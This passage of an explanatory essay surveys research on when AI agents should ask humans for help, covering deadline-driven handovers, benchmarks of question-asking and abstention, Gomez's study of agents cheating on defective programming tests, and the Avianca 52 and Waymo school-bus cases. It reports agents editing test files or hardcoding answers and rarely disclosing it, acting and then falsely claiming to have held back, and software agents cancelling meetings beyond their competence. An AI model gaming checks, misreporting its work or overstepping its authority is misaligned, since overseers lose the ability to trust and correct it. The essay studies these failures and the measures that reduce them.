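Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a system their research group at the University of Southern California used to run its own meetings, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each person had a software agent, called Friday, that could reschedule a meeting if its user was late, volunteer them to give a talk, or order their lunch.

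The first version learned from users' past choices which decisions to make itself and which to pass on. When it passed one on, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without any news. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but in daily use the agents still made some spectacular mistakes:

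- One agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out and forced it to choose.
- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, again after a time limit ran out.

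In two of these cases, the agent asked for help, got no reply, and then made a decision it was not competent to make. It had learned nothing new about what its user wanted during the five minutes it waited. A time limit on waiting is useful only if the agent has something reasonable to do when the time runs out.

The payments example shows why the design is still tempting. Suppose the agent calls the engineer and, if she doesn't answer, switches to the backup on its own judgement. With ten minutes left, this plan costs about 8.3, less than the 9.1 for calling her and then holding the batch. But the calculation assumes the agent's 90% figure is accurate, and the plan treats silence as consent, which a company that requires approval cannot allow.

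In their second version, Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence. An agent might ask the user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if no reply comes, ask again, and only then decide. To compare sequences, they combined the likely quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, the harm done by waiting for a reply, and the benefits and drawbacks of a delay.

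In their analysis, an agent should take a decision back from the user once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of having the user decide. If a reply is equally likely at every moment and the harm from waiting does not accelerate, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A hard deadline changes the comparison because the harm jumps at a known moment.

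Delaying the meeting is a "coordination change", an action that costs something but moves the deadline. It is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer or can't be reached. In the payments example, with two minutes left and a fallback cost of 20, pushing the batch back by ten minutes would cut the cost of asking from 16.5 to about 8.7. Since acting alone costs 10, the delay is worthwhile if it costs less than about 1.3.

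The best sequence also depends on where the user is. People at their desks answered Friday in five minutes on average, but people on handheld devices took an hour. If the engineer took an hour on average, a call with ten minutes left would cost about 28 in the payments example, and the agent should not rely on it. The researchers' own estimates show a similar effect. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first and then deciding scored 41.9, deciding immediately 14.8, and waiting indefinitely −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no better than deciding immediately.

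Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that after the redesign the agents repeated none of the four serious mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. For most users, the agents decided on at least half of the delays themselves, so they did not avoid the serious mistakes simply by asking about everything.

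This evidence from real use is encouraging, but the designers were among the users, and there was no comparison group. The redesign also added some crude safeguards, including a penalty setting that in effect prevented a fourth delay of the same meeting. Some users also adapted to the agents and began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late and moved the meeting.

### Asking before the choice is urgent

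An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for help earlier, though the last useful moment to ask may come before the deadline. When each step builds on the previous one, a late answer can leave the agent with more work to redo than it has time for.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed one piece of information from an agent's instructions, supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions, and counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. In a set of short tasks using software tools, agents that learned the missing goal at the 10% point succeeded 78% of the time. This fell to 50% at the 30% point and 39% at the 70% point, no better than the 40% for agents that never learned it. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly,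 but agents that received it at the 90% point succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 33% for those that never received it.

The evidence suggests that early answers usually help more, and that how fast they lose value depends on the task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all, but their own results on repairing software don't support such a general claim. In those tasks, agents that learned the goal at the 90% point still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never did. The samples were small, with around 20 combinations of model and task behind each of the figures for goals.

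In a set of simulated office tasks where models could decide for themselves when to ask, only two models asked at all, and both asked late. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. Judging by the short tasks, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value by then.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) show mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that an agent can do better by asking for help before it has finished everything it can do alone. In their model, an agent lacks some information, which it can look for in old records or request from a person who is only sometimes available. If the agent has other work, it should ask immediately and do that work while it waits. Otherwise it would lose time waiting, so it may as well search the records first. In one of their examples, the chance that the person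 ends up answering rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added, and asking immediately is the optimal policy.

The agent can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. For the payments agent, that means checking the backup while the phone rings and hanging up if the check answers the question. A withdrawn call still wakes the engineer, though, so Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties to notifying a person and to taking up her time with an answer. In an example where an answer and each period of delay both carry a penalty of 1, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for a notification is 1.5 or less. If that penalty is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches, and if it is 60, only after six.

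The model has no hard deadline, because delay costs the same amount in every period. Adding a deadline would usually strengthen the case for asking early if the fallback is expensive, as it is in the first two columns of the payments table. When several agents share one person, the best time to ask also depends on what the other agents need from that person.

### Where language models put the threshold

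DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models behave as their rule recommends. They asked eight models to predict real decisions people had faced, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a human. The prompt included a clue about how reliable the prediction was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had got their loans. The researchers varied this clue to estimate the accuracy at which each model passed half of its cases to a human.

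The prompt in this first test did not say how bad it would be to make an error or ask a question, so each model had to judge that for itself. The last column below shows each model's implied judgment, calculated by applying the threshold rule in reverse. This calculation is not from the paper.

| Model | Accuracy at which it asks half the time | Implied cost of an error, if a question costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
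| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The thresholds are approximate, because the researchers fitted straight lines to data that in several cases rose and fell unevenly, but the differences between models are large. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as a question, and the smaller GPT-5-nano as if it were about eleven times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. In the payments example, an error is fifty times as bad as a question, so six of the eight models would ask too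 rarely unless someone told them this.

The researchers also estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy. They removed the clue, measured how often the model asked for help, and worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same rate. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

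An organisation that checks only the average of a model's estimates of its own accuracy can wrongly conclude that those estimates are reliable. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a question, so a model should ask when it is less than 75% sure of its answer. They also tried letting the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected penalty.

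| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs made almost no difference to the Qwen model unless it also used extended reasoning. Extended reasoning without stated costs did not help either, because the model's predictions improved but it also acted on them more readily. The extended-reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

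Further training worked best. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples that took the accuracy from the clue, calculated the expected penalty for an error and compared it with the penalty for asking. The trained model then chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which the training had not covered, and when the penalty for an error was up to fifty times the penalty for asking.

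This solves less of the problem than it seems to, because the clue gave the model the hardest number to estimate, its probability of being right. Training had taught the model to use that number, but it still could not estimate it. When the researchers removed the clue, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and generally too high. Its arithmetic remained correct, but when an error counted four times as heavily against it as a question, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

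### When the numbers are guesses

One objection is that all these calculations need figures nobody has. The company cannot say that a bad batch costs exactly 100, and the agent's 90% estimate may be unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they assume costs are known and fixed, and Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities or has estimates of them.

The payments example supports the objection. If an error costs 50 instead of 100, the agent should no longer ask with ten minutes left. If it costs 200, the agent should ask even with two minutes left and the expensive fallback. The assumption about reply times is doubtful too. An engineer who hasn't picked up after two minutes is probably asleep or has her phone on silent, so the agent should lower its estimate of the chance of a reply with each unanswered ring, and it may need to give up or try somebody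 else sooner.

When the choice between asking and acting alone is close, a wrong choice does little harm. With ten minutes left, wrongly acting alone adds less than 1 to the expected loss compared with asking. Serious mistakes come from figures that are badly wrong, most likely the agent's confidence. If the agent reports 95% when its true chance of being right is 70%, it calculates an expected loss of 5 from acting alone when the real figure is 30.

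Scerri and colleagues varied their agents' penalties one at a time to test how sensitive the agents were. Near the original settings, small changes made little difference to when the agents asked for help, but elsewhere a small change could alter their behaviour sharply. Agents asked in the most situations when the penalty for waiting was moderate. An agent could decide alone when the penalty was low, and it also decided alone when the penalty was very high because it could not risk getting no reply. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will ask more often as the stakes rise.

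People can also set the rules directly. LookOut let users choose the probability at which it started to ask and the probability at which it started to act, without assigning a value to anything. Electric Elves let users forbid particular actions, and one such rule made the agent hand over the decision five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether its user would attend. The payments company could require the agent to call at least eight minutes before the deadline, never switch to an untested copy without approval, and hold the batch if nobody answers. Its engineers can use rough calculations to choose these rules in advance, so that the agent only has to follow them on the night. If the agent still needs a probability, the company's records of how often earlier switches to the backup succeeded are probably a better source than the agent's own opinion.

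## Whether AI agents use a channel when they are given one

The payments company can require its agent to call eight minutes before the deadline, but the rule only helps if the agent follows it. Suppose the repaired database has to pass an automatic test before it goes back online, but a fault in the test makes it reject a sound repair. The agent could tell the engineer, edit the test until the repair passes, or keep trying until the batch runs. If it does either of the last two without calling, it has missed a request.

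OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of a July 2026 security incident, in which its models rarely gave up on test tasks that appeared impossible.

### A reporting tool and a written policy

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether a reporting tool gives agents an alternative to cheating. She gave eight models nine programming problems with defective tests. Some of the tests accepted only one answer where the problem allowed several, and others contained wrong data, so an agent could write a correct program and still fail. It could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test files.

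Each model attempted each problem five times in each of four conditions, for 360 runs per condition. In the first condition, agents had neither a reporting tool nor a policy. In the second, they had a tool for telling a human reviewer what was wrong, what they had tried and what the reviewer should look at. In the third, they had a written policy that prohibited cheating and listed examples. In the fourth, they had both the tool and the policy. Gomez also tried a short instruction against cheating, with no tool or policy document.

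| | Runs with cheating | Leaving out edits where the program was correct | Runs with a report | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% | – | 50.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 4.7% | – | 53.1% |
| Both | 5.3% | 3.6% | 26.4% | 52.5% |
| Short instruction only | 16.9% | 7.8% | – | 50.3% |

The second column is calculated from Gomez's audit of the edited tests. She counts every edit to a test file as cheating, but in most of these runs the agent had also written a correct program. If those runs are excluded, the four main conditions stay in the same order, but adding the tool to the policy reduces cheating only slightly, from 17 runs to 13. The broader count is still the better measure of missed requests, because agents mentioned the edit in their submitted answer in only 3 of 95 cases.

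The tool alone did about as well as the short instruction on the broader count and somewhat worse on the narrower one. That modest effect may not come from the tool itself, because its instructions told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". When agents had both tool and policy, the wording also changed from "do not complete the task" to an order to escalate. Gomez acknowledges that her design can't separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of being told to use it. A company can easily supply both, but it shouldn't expect much from adding a tool without saying when to use it.

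Agents in the combined condition solved slightly more problems than at baseline, although the margin of error allows for a loss of about five percentage points. Their runs cost about 4% less, a difference that could be chance. The policy alone raised the cost per run by 14%, and runs with the short instruction cost 16.6% more than those with the combination. Gomez suggests that agents deliberate for longer when they are given a prohibition without a constructive alternative.

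### Two models that resisted

Six of the eight models never cheated when they had both the tool and the policy. Four of them had already stopped cheating with the policy alone, so adding the tool eliminated the remaining cheating in only two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok 4.5.

All the remaining cheating came from two Google models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 55.6% at baseline to 24.4% with both measures. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate fell from 24.4% to 17.8%, but it cheated more often than at baseline with the tool alone (28.9%), the policy alone (31.1%) and the short instruction (48.9%). Each figure is based on 45 runs, and of the three increases, only the rise to 48.9% is too large to attribute easily to chance.

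The number of reports a model filed did not reliably predict whether it cheated. With both measures in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed reports in 24 of its 45 runs, more than any other model, and cheated in 11 of the others. Gemini 3.5 Flash filed none. Kimi K2.7 Code filed only two and never cheated.

Agents almost never reported and cheated in the same run, though. They filed 154 reports across the two conditions with the tool, and cheated in only two of those runs. Reporting also wasn't just a way of giving up. With both measures in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in 24 runs, and 10 of those runs also ended in a correct program.

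### What agents noticed and did not report

Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect. For comparison, Gomez had another language model search the agents' visible reasoning and code comments for complaints about the tests, and 85.8% of the complaints it found matched the actual defect.

Agents could file reports only on problems that had a defect, because Gomez ran the nine sound problems without the reporting tool. The reports look very reliable on the defective problems, which shows that an agent reporting a faulty test has usually found the fault. It doesn't show how often an agent would wake the engineer about a test that was fine. An appendix mentions reports from Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems with no known defect, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's count of 43 accurate reports out of 43 for that model.

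More worryingly, agents often identified the defect without reporting it accurately. In the 720 runs where the tool was available, the agent's reasoning or comments correctly identified the defect 275 times, or 348 times if reports are also counted. These figures imply that in about 195 of the 275 runs (71%), the agent did not file an accurate report. Some of these agents may have solved the problem and noted the defect in their submission, so not every case was necessarily a missed request. But across all five conditions, agents expressed some concern about the tests in 44.3% of runs and included one in their submitted answer in only 11.8%.

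The engineer would see only what the agent sent her. If the company runs software that reads the agent's reasoning as it works, that software could call her when the agent doesn't. Monitoring and the agent's own reports complement each other, since 73 of the 348 detections came from reports alone.

The main limit on all these findings is that they rest on nine problems from one source, and cheating rates varied greatly between problems. At baseline, agents cheated in 2.5% of runs on one problem and 77.5% on another. Gomez also dropped six models that cheated in fewer than 8% of the baseline runs, so 23.6% overstates how often models in general cheat on these tasks. Because Gomez used the same baseline runs to select models, those that cheated unusually often by chance were more likely to be included, which probably exaggerates the improvement a little.

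Gomez works for the organisation Wiser Human and is testing a method she proposed herself. In her earlier study, a reporting channel reduced harmful actions in a simulated blackmail scenario from 38.7% to 1.2%. She fixed the definition of cheating before the analysis and released her code, which makes the new result easier to check. Independent researchers still need to repeat it on other kinds of task.

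### Stopping when a task cannot be done properly

"Agentic abstention" means an agent's decision to hold back from a task, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. According to Gomez's summary, *Agentic abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could not resolve. Most models recognised fewer than half of the cases in which they should have stopped, and they stopped as soon as the evidence justified it in even fewer.

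*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs its tasks so that an agent cannot do well by refusing everything. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single changed detail means that it should refuse or ask. For example, a file might be labelled as the 2024 version when the official register lists the 2025 version. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

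Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the 263 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases that called for action and held back in 59.1% of the cases that called for restraint.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Liu and colleagues' tasks but cheated the most in Gomez's experiment. A likely reason is that Gomez's agents could make a failing test pass by editing it, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents mostly had to recognise that something was missing or inconsistent to hold back. A company that wants to know whether its agent will call the engineer should test it in both situations.

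The failures took several forms. When they should have held back, the agents:

- refused or asked, and took no improper action, in 59.9% of runs
- went ahead without objecting in 19.7%
- took no improper action but didn't clearly refuse or ask in 17.8%
- acted, and then claimed to have held back, in 2.6%

The silent halts do no direct harm, and Liu and colleagues rank them as the mildest failure. They are more serious under a deadline, because the engineer may assume that a silent agent is still working. The false claims are rare but worse, because they give her a reason not to check.

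Some agents acted before checking the task properly. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. But in tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the relevant information from one of its tools. Similarly, agents in Gomez's runs often identified a defect and didn't report it.

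The agents were also no more cautious when more was at stake, contrary to the threshold rule. In the versions where they should have held back, they refused or asked in 63.0% of tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and in 62.0% of tasks that only required a report.

Newer models did not always do better. Later Claude models improved by 13 percentage points at holding back and later Gemini models by 22, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and used a language model to judge the replies, so small differences between models mean little. Software wrote all the tasks, but three people who checked 100 of the pairs rated at least 94% of them well designed.

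### Asking for missing information

When an agent can do a task but lacks some information, the problem is easiest to handle if the gap is visible in the instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask questions, which asked one for 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included complete instructions, the agent chose correctly between asking and answering in about 84% of cases. Other methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how well they chose, so the rate of asking isn't enough to judge an agent.

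Many gaps in the information an agent needs appear only once work is under way. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 software and database tasks. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing without knowing how short a quick stop was. Agents could ask questions of a language model simulating a human, which gave the missing information if the question addressed one of the gaps and otherwise answered "irrelevant question".

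The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask for what was missing. The last two columns show what share of the missing information it asked about and what share of its questions were relevant.

| | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
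|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
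| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The falls in success are large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 39.3%. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never passed by guessing. In ordinary work, an agent can often guess a missing detail correctly, so the share of gaps it asks about is a fairer measure than its success rate. That share is still low, especially for software, where every model asked about fewer than 40% of the gaps.

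The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and filled the gaps with confident assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps but often did nothing about them. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Gulati and colleagues report similarly wide differences between models across the LHAW study's 285 tasks.

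Trinh and colleagues' results also suggest a limit to how early an agent should ask. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could read only the instructions. The payments agent therefore can't put all its questions into one call at the start, because it has to inspect the database first. It should probably begin with the inspections most likely to raise a question.

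Answering an agent's questions helps more with some gaps in its instructions than with others. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would improve if they received the information they asked for. Task completion would rise by 15.4 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8.0 points when background information was missing. When the instructions left out a restriction on how to do the work, completion would rise by only 1.2 points and compliance with the restriction by 4.5. These estimates don't come from actual conversations. It makes sense that restrictions are the hardest case, because an agent can finish the job without discovering that it has broken one. The company should tell the payments agent in advance which records it may not alter, rather than rely on it to ask.

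### Asking in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a rare study of how often an agent asks questions outside a test. It draws on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study on its blog, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

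Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to request missing passwords or access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%).

An agent with good judgment would ask more on harder tasks. But Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The company also used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. A record of questions can't include those the agent failed to ask, so users' reasons for interrupting are the best available clue to missed requests. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in some of those cases the agent could presumably have asked first.

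These figures help explain why the benchmark results look so much worse. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could not fill without asking, while a typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds and often has a user present who can correct a wrong guess. The case of the engineer asleep at home is closer to the benchmark, because she hasn't seen the agent's guess and can't correct it.

Developers have begun to train for this behaviour. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed rewarding models in training when they identify a broken task and stop safely. Trinh and colleagues offer some evidence that such training can work. After they rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones,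 it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa, although each test used only 30 tasks.

A reward for stopping suits a programming test better than the payments repair, because an agent that stops during the test loses only a score. The payments agent needs to learn to call the engineer and then continue with any work it can safely undo.

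### Deadlines and slow replies

None of these experiments tested a short deadline or a slow human reply. Gomez ended each run after 20 minutes, but the limit was the same in every condition and her instructions to the agents didn't mention it. Her reporting tool immediately returned a fixed message that the report was in a queue and the agent didn't need to make further attempts. In Liu and colleagues' tasks, a question counted as the agent's final answer, so nobody replied to it. The simulated human in Trinh and colleagues' study replied at once and always gave the right information when the agent asked a relevant question.

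Asking was therefore unusually easy for these agents, and many still didn't ask. They might ask even less if they had to wait several minutes for an answer, though a model that can weigh tradeoffs might also respond to a deadline by asking sooner. The fixed message in Gomez's study also made reporting easier than in the payments case, because it released the agent from its task. The payments agent has to keep repairing the database after it calls, listen for an answer, and hold the batch if none comes.

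Researchers could adapt the paired tasks to test agents under time pressure. They could give an agent the same faulty repair with ten minutes left and with two, and have the simulated engineer answer after thirty seconds, after five minutes or not at all. They could then count the calls to see whether time pressure discourages agents from contacting the engineer. When the engineer doesn't answer, they could check whether the agent takes the fallback its instructions specify or treats the silence as permission.

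## Requests that are misread or wrongly answered

An agent that asks for help in time can still fail to get the help it needs. The supervisor may not realise that the agent is asking for something, may understand the question but answer it wrongly, or may give a correct answer that is out of date by the time the agent acts on it. These failures need different remedies. Asking more urgently, for example, does not correct a wrong answer.

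### "Priority": Avianca Flight 52

On the evening of 25 January 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 from Colombia was approaching New York in bad weather with 158 people on board. Controllers had put it in holding patterns three times, for a total of 77 minutes. The first officer handled the radio because the captain's English was limited. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), which sets the radio messages beside the cockpit recording.

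At 20:44 a controller told the crew to expect to wait until 21:05. The first officer replied that he thought they needed "priority". When the controller asked how long they could hold, he said about five minutes. When the controller asked for their alternate airport, he said it had been Boston, but they couldn't get there now and would run out of fuel.

A second controller, who was listening in, phoned the approach controllers just as the first officer was giving that last answer, and later said he had missed part of it. He told them the flight could hold for only five more minutes, but he didn't mention fuel, Boston or "priority". Less than half a minute later, the flight had permission to leave the holding pattern for Kennedy airport.

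Both sides now believed that the controllers had granted the request. The two controllers had taken "priority" to mean leaving the holding pattern within five minutes, for either Kennedy or Boston. The crew expected special treatment all the way to the runway, and at 21:09 one of them said, "they are giving us priority." But the approach controllers were handling the flight routinely and had already sent it in a full circle to make room for other traffic.

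At 21:23 the crew abandoned their first attempt to land. The captain told the first officer to say they had an emergency. The first officer confirmed a heading to the tower and added that they would try again and were running out of fuel. The tower said "okay". The captain asked more than once whether the first officer had passed the message on, and the first officer said he had.

At 21:26 another controller proposed taking the aircraft 15 miles north-east before turning it back, and asked whether that was fine "with you and your fuel". The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much." Six minutes later the engines began to fail. He told the controller that they had lost two engines and needed "priority", the same word he had used 48 minutes earlier. The aircraft hit a hillside on Long Island, killing 73 people.

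Controllers told the investigators that they would respond immediately to "mayday", "pan, pan, pan" or "emergency". They said they would do their utmost for a pilot who asked for "priority", but that the word did not require a specific response. The first officer had reason to think it did, because Boeing's bulletins told crews who were very low on fuel to request "priority handling", and Avianca's own procedures used the same term. According to the FAA's *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (1990), an Avianca captain testified that the airline did not train crews to use specific words when they needed priority because of low fuel.

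The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's poor fuel management and failure to communicate an emergency. It listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Board member Christopher Hart disagreed with the second finding in a statement reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, arguing that "mayday" and "emergency" were already standard and that the pilots had not used them. Hart is right that the words existed, but standard words help only if senders have learned to use them, and this crew's manuals had taught them a different one.

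The board thought the controllers' interpretation was reasonable, but said that asking why the flight needed priority might have cleared up the confusion. It would also have helped if the first officer had said how many minutes of fuel he had left, because every aircraft in a holding pattern is, in a loose sense, running out of fuel. The only figure he gave was the five minutes, which reached the next controllers without the reason for it.

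### A wrong "No": the Austin school bus

The controller asked whether the detour was fine and was told "I guess so." The controller would have learned more by asking how many minutes of fuel remained, because "I guess so" would not have answered that. A driverless car in Austin, Texas, also sent a yes-or-no question and received a clear but wrong answer.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

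1. An empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo contacted a remote assistant with the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

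Nobody was hurt. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question. That is plausible, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the assistant said "No". It has not published what the assistant could see, whether the picture was live, or how long the assistant took to answer. A flashing light can look dark in a still image, and a stop arm is hard to see from some angles, so the assistant may have missed them. The assistant may also have misunderstood the question, or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, warns against trying to anticipate the findings and expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would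 mean 2027 or early 2028.

This case is separate from an earlier Waymo software fault that is easily confused with it. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Waymo explained that some of its cars had stopped for school buses, then driven on because their software determined that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the assistant's wrong answer.

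In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry may explain why the cars keep passing school buses, but nothing published about it so far explains the assistant's answer.

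### Faults in the question

The question was badly designed for this decision, whatever the investigators find. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was something else, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. "Active signals" is also a little ambiguous, since a bus has turn signals too. If the question had been "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out?", the assistant would have known what to look for.

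A yes-or-no question also gives the assistant no way to express doubt. An assistant with a poor view has to guess, and the car can't distinguish a guess from a confident answer. A third option, "can't tell", would be just as quick to choose, and the car could respond by staying where it was.

The prompt, as the NTSB quotes it, didn't mention what the car had detected. The car had stopped for the bus, so its software presumably had some evidence that it should. Even an assistant who is nearly always right is much less reliable when contradicting good evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software correctly gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 encounters, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly say "No" in 18 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and assistants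 rightly say "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers are wrong, or about one in six.

It would be better for the car to ask the assistant a neutral question first and reveal what it has detected only if the answer conflicts with that evidence. An assistant who first reads "stop arm detected" may just agree, which would add little to what the car already knew. If the answer does conflict, the car could say, "I detect flashing red lights and a stop arm. Please look again."

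The Waymo acted on a single "No", although a wrong "No" was far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting across the road from a bus that had finished loading, while a wrong "No" sent it past a bus that children were boarding. The car could have waited for a second answer at little cost, because it had already stopped. (Whether a vehicle should be able to reject an assistant's advice altogether is a separate question.)

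### Answers that go out of date

A correct answer can also cause an accident if it comes too late. For example, a driverless car on a two-way street might find a delivery van blocking its lane, send a human assistant a picture, and ask whether the oncoming lane is clear. The car can see 150 metres ahead, and oncoming traffic travels at 15 metres a second, so a vehicle just out of sight could reach the van in ten seconds. Passing the van takes four seconds, so the car must start within six seconds of taking the picture.

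| Seconds after the picture | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car takes the picture. The lane is clear. |
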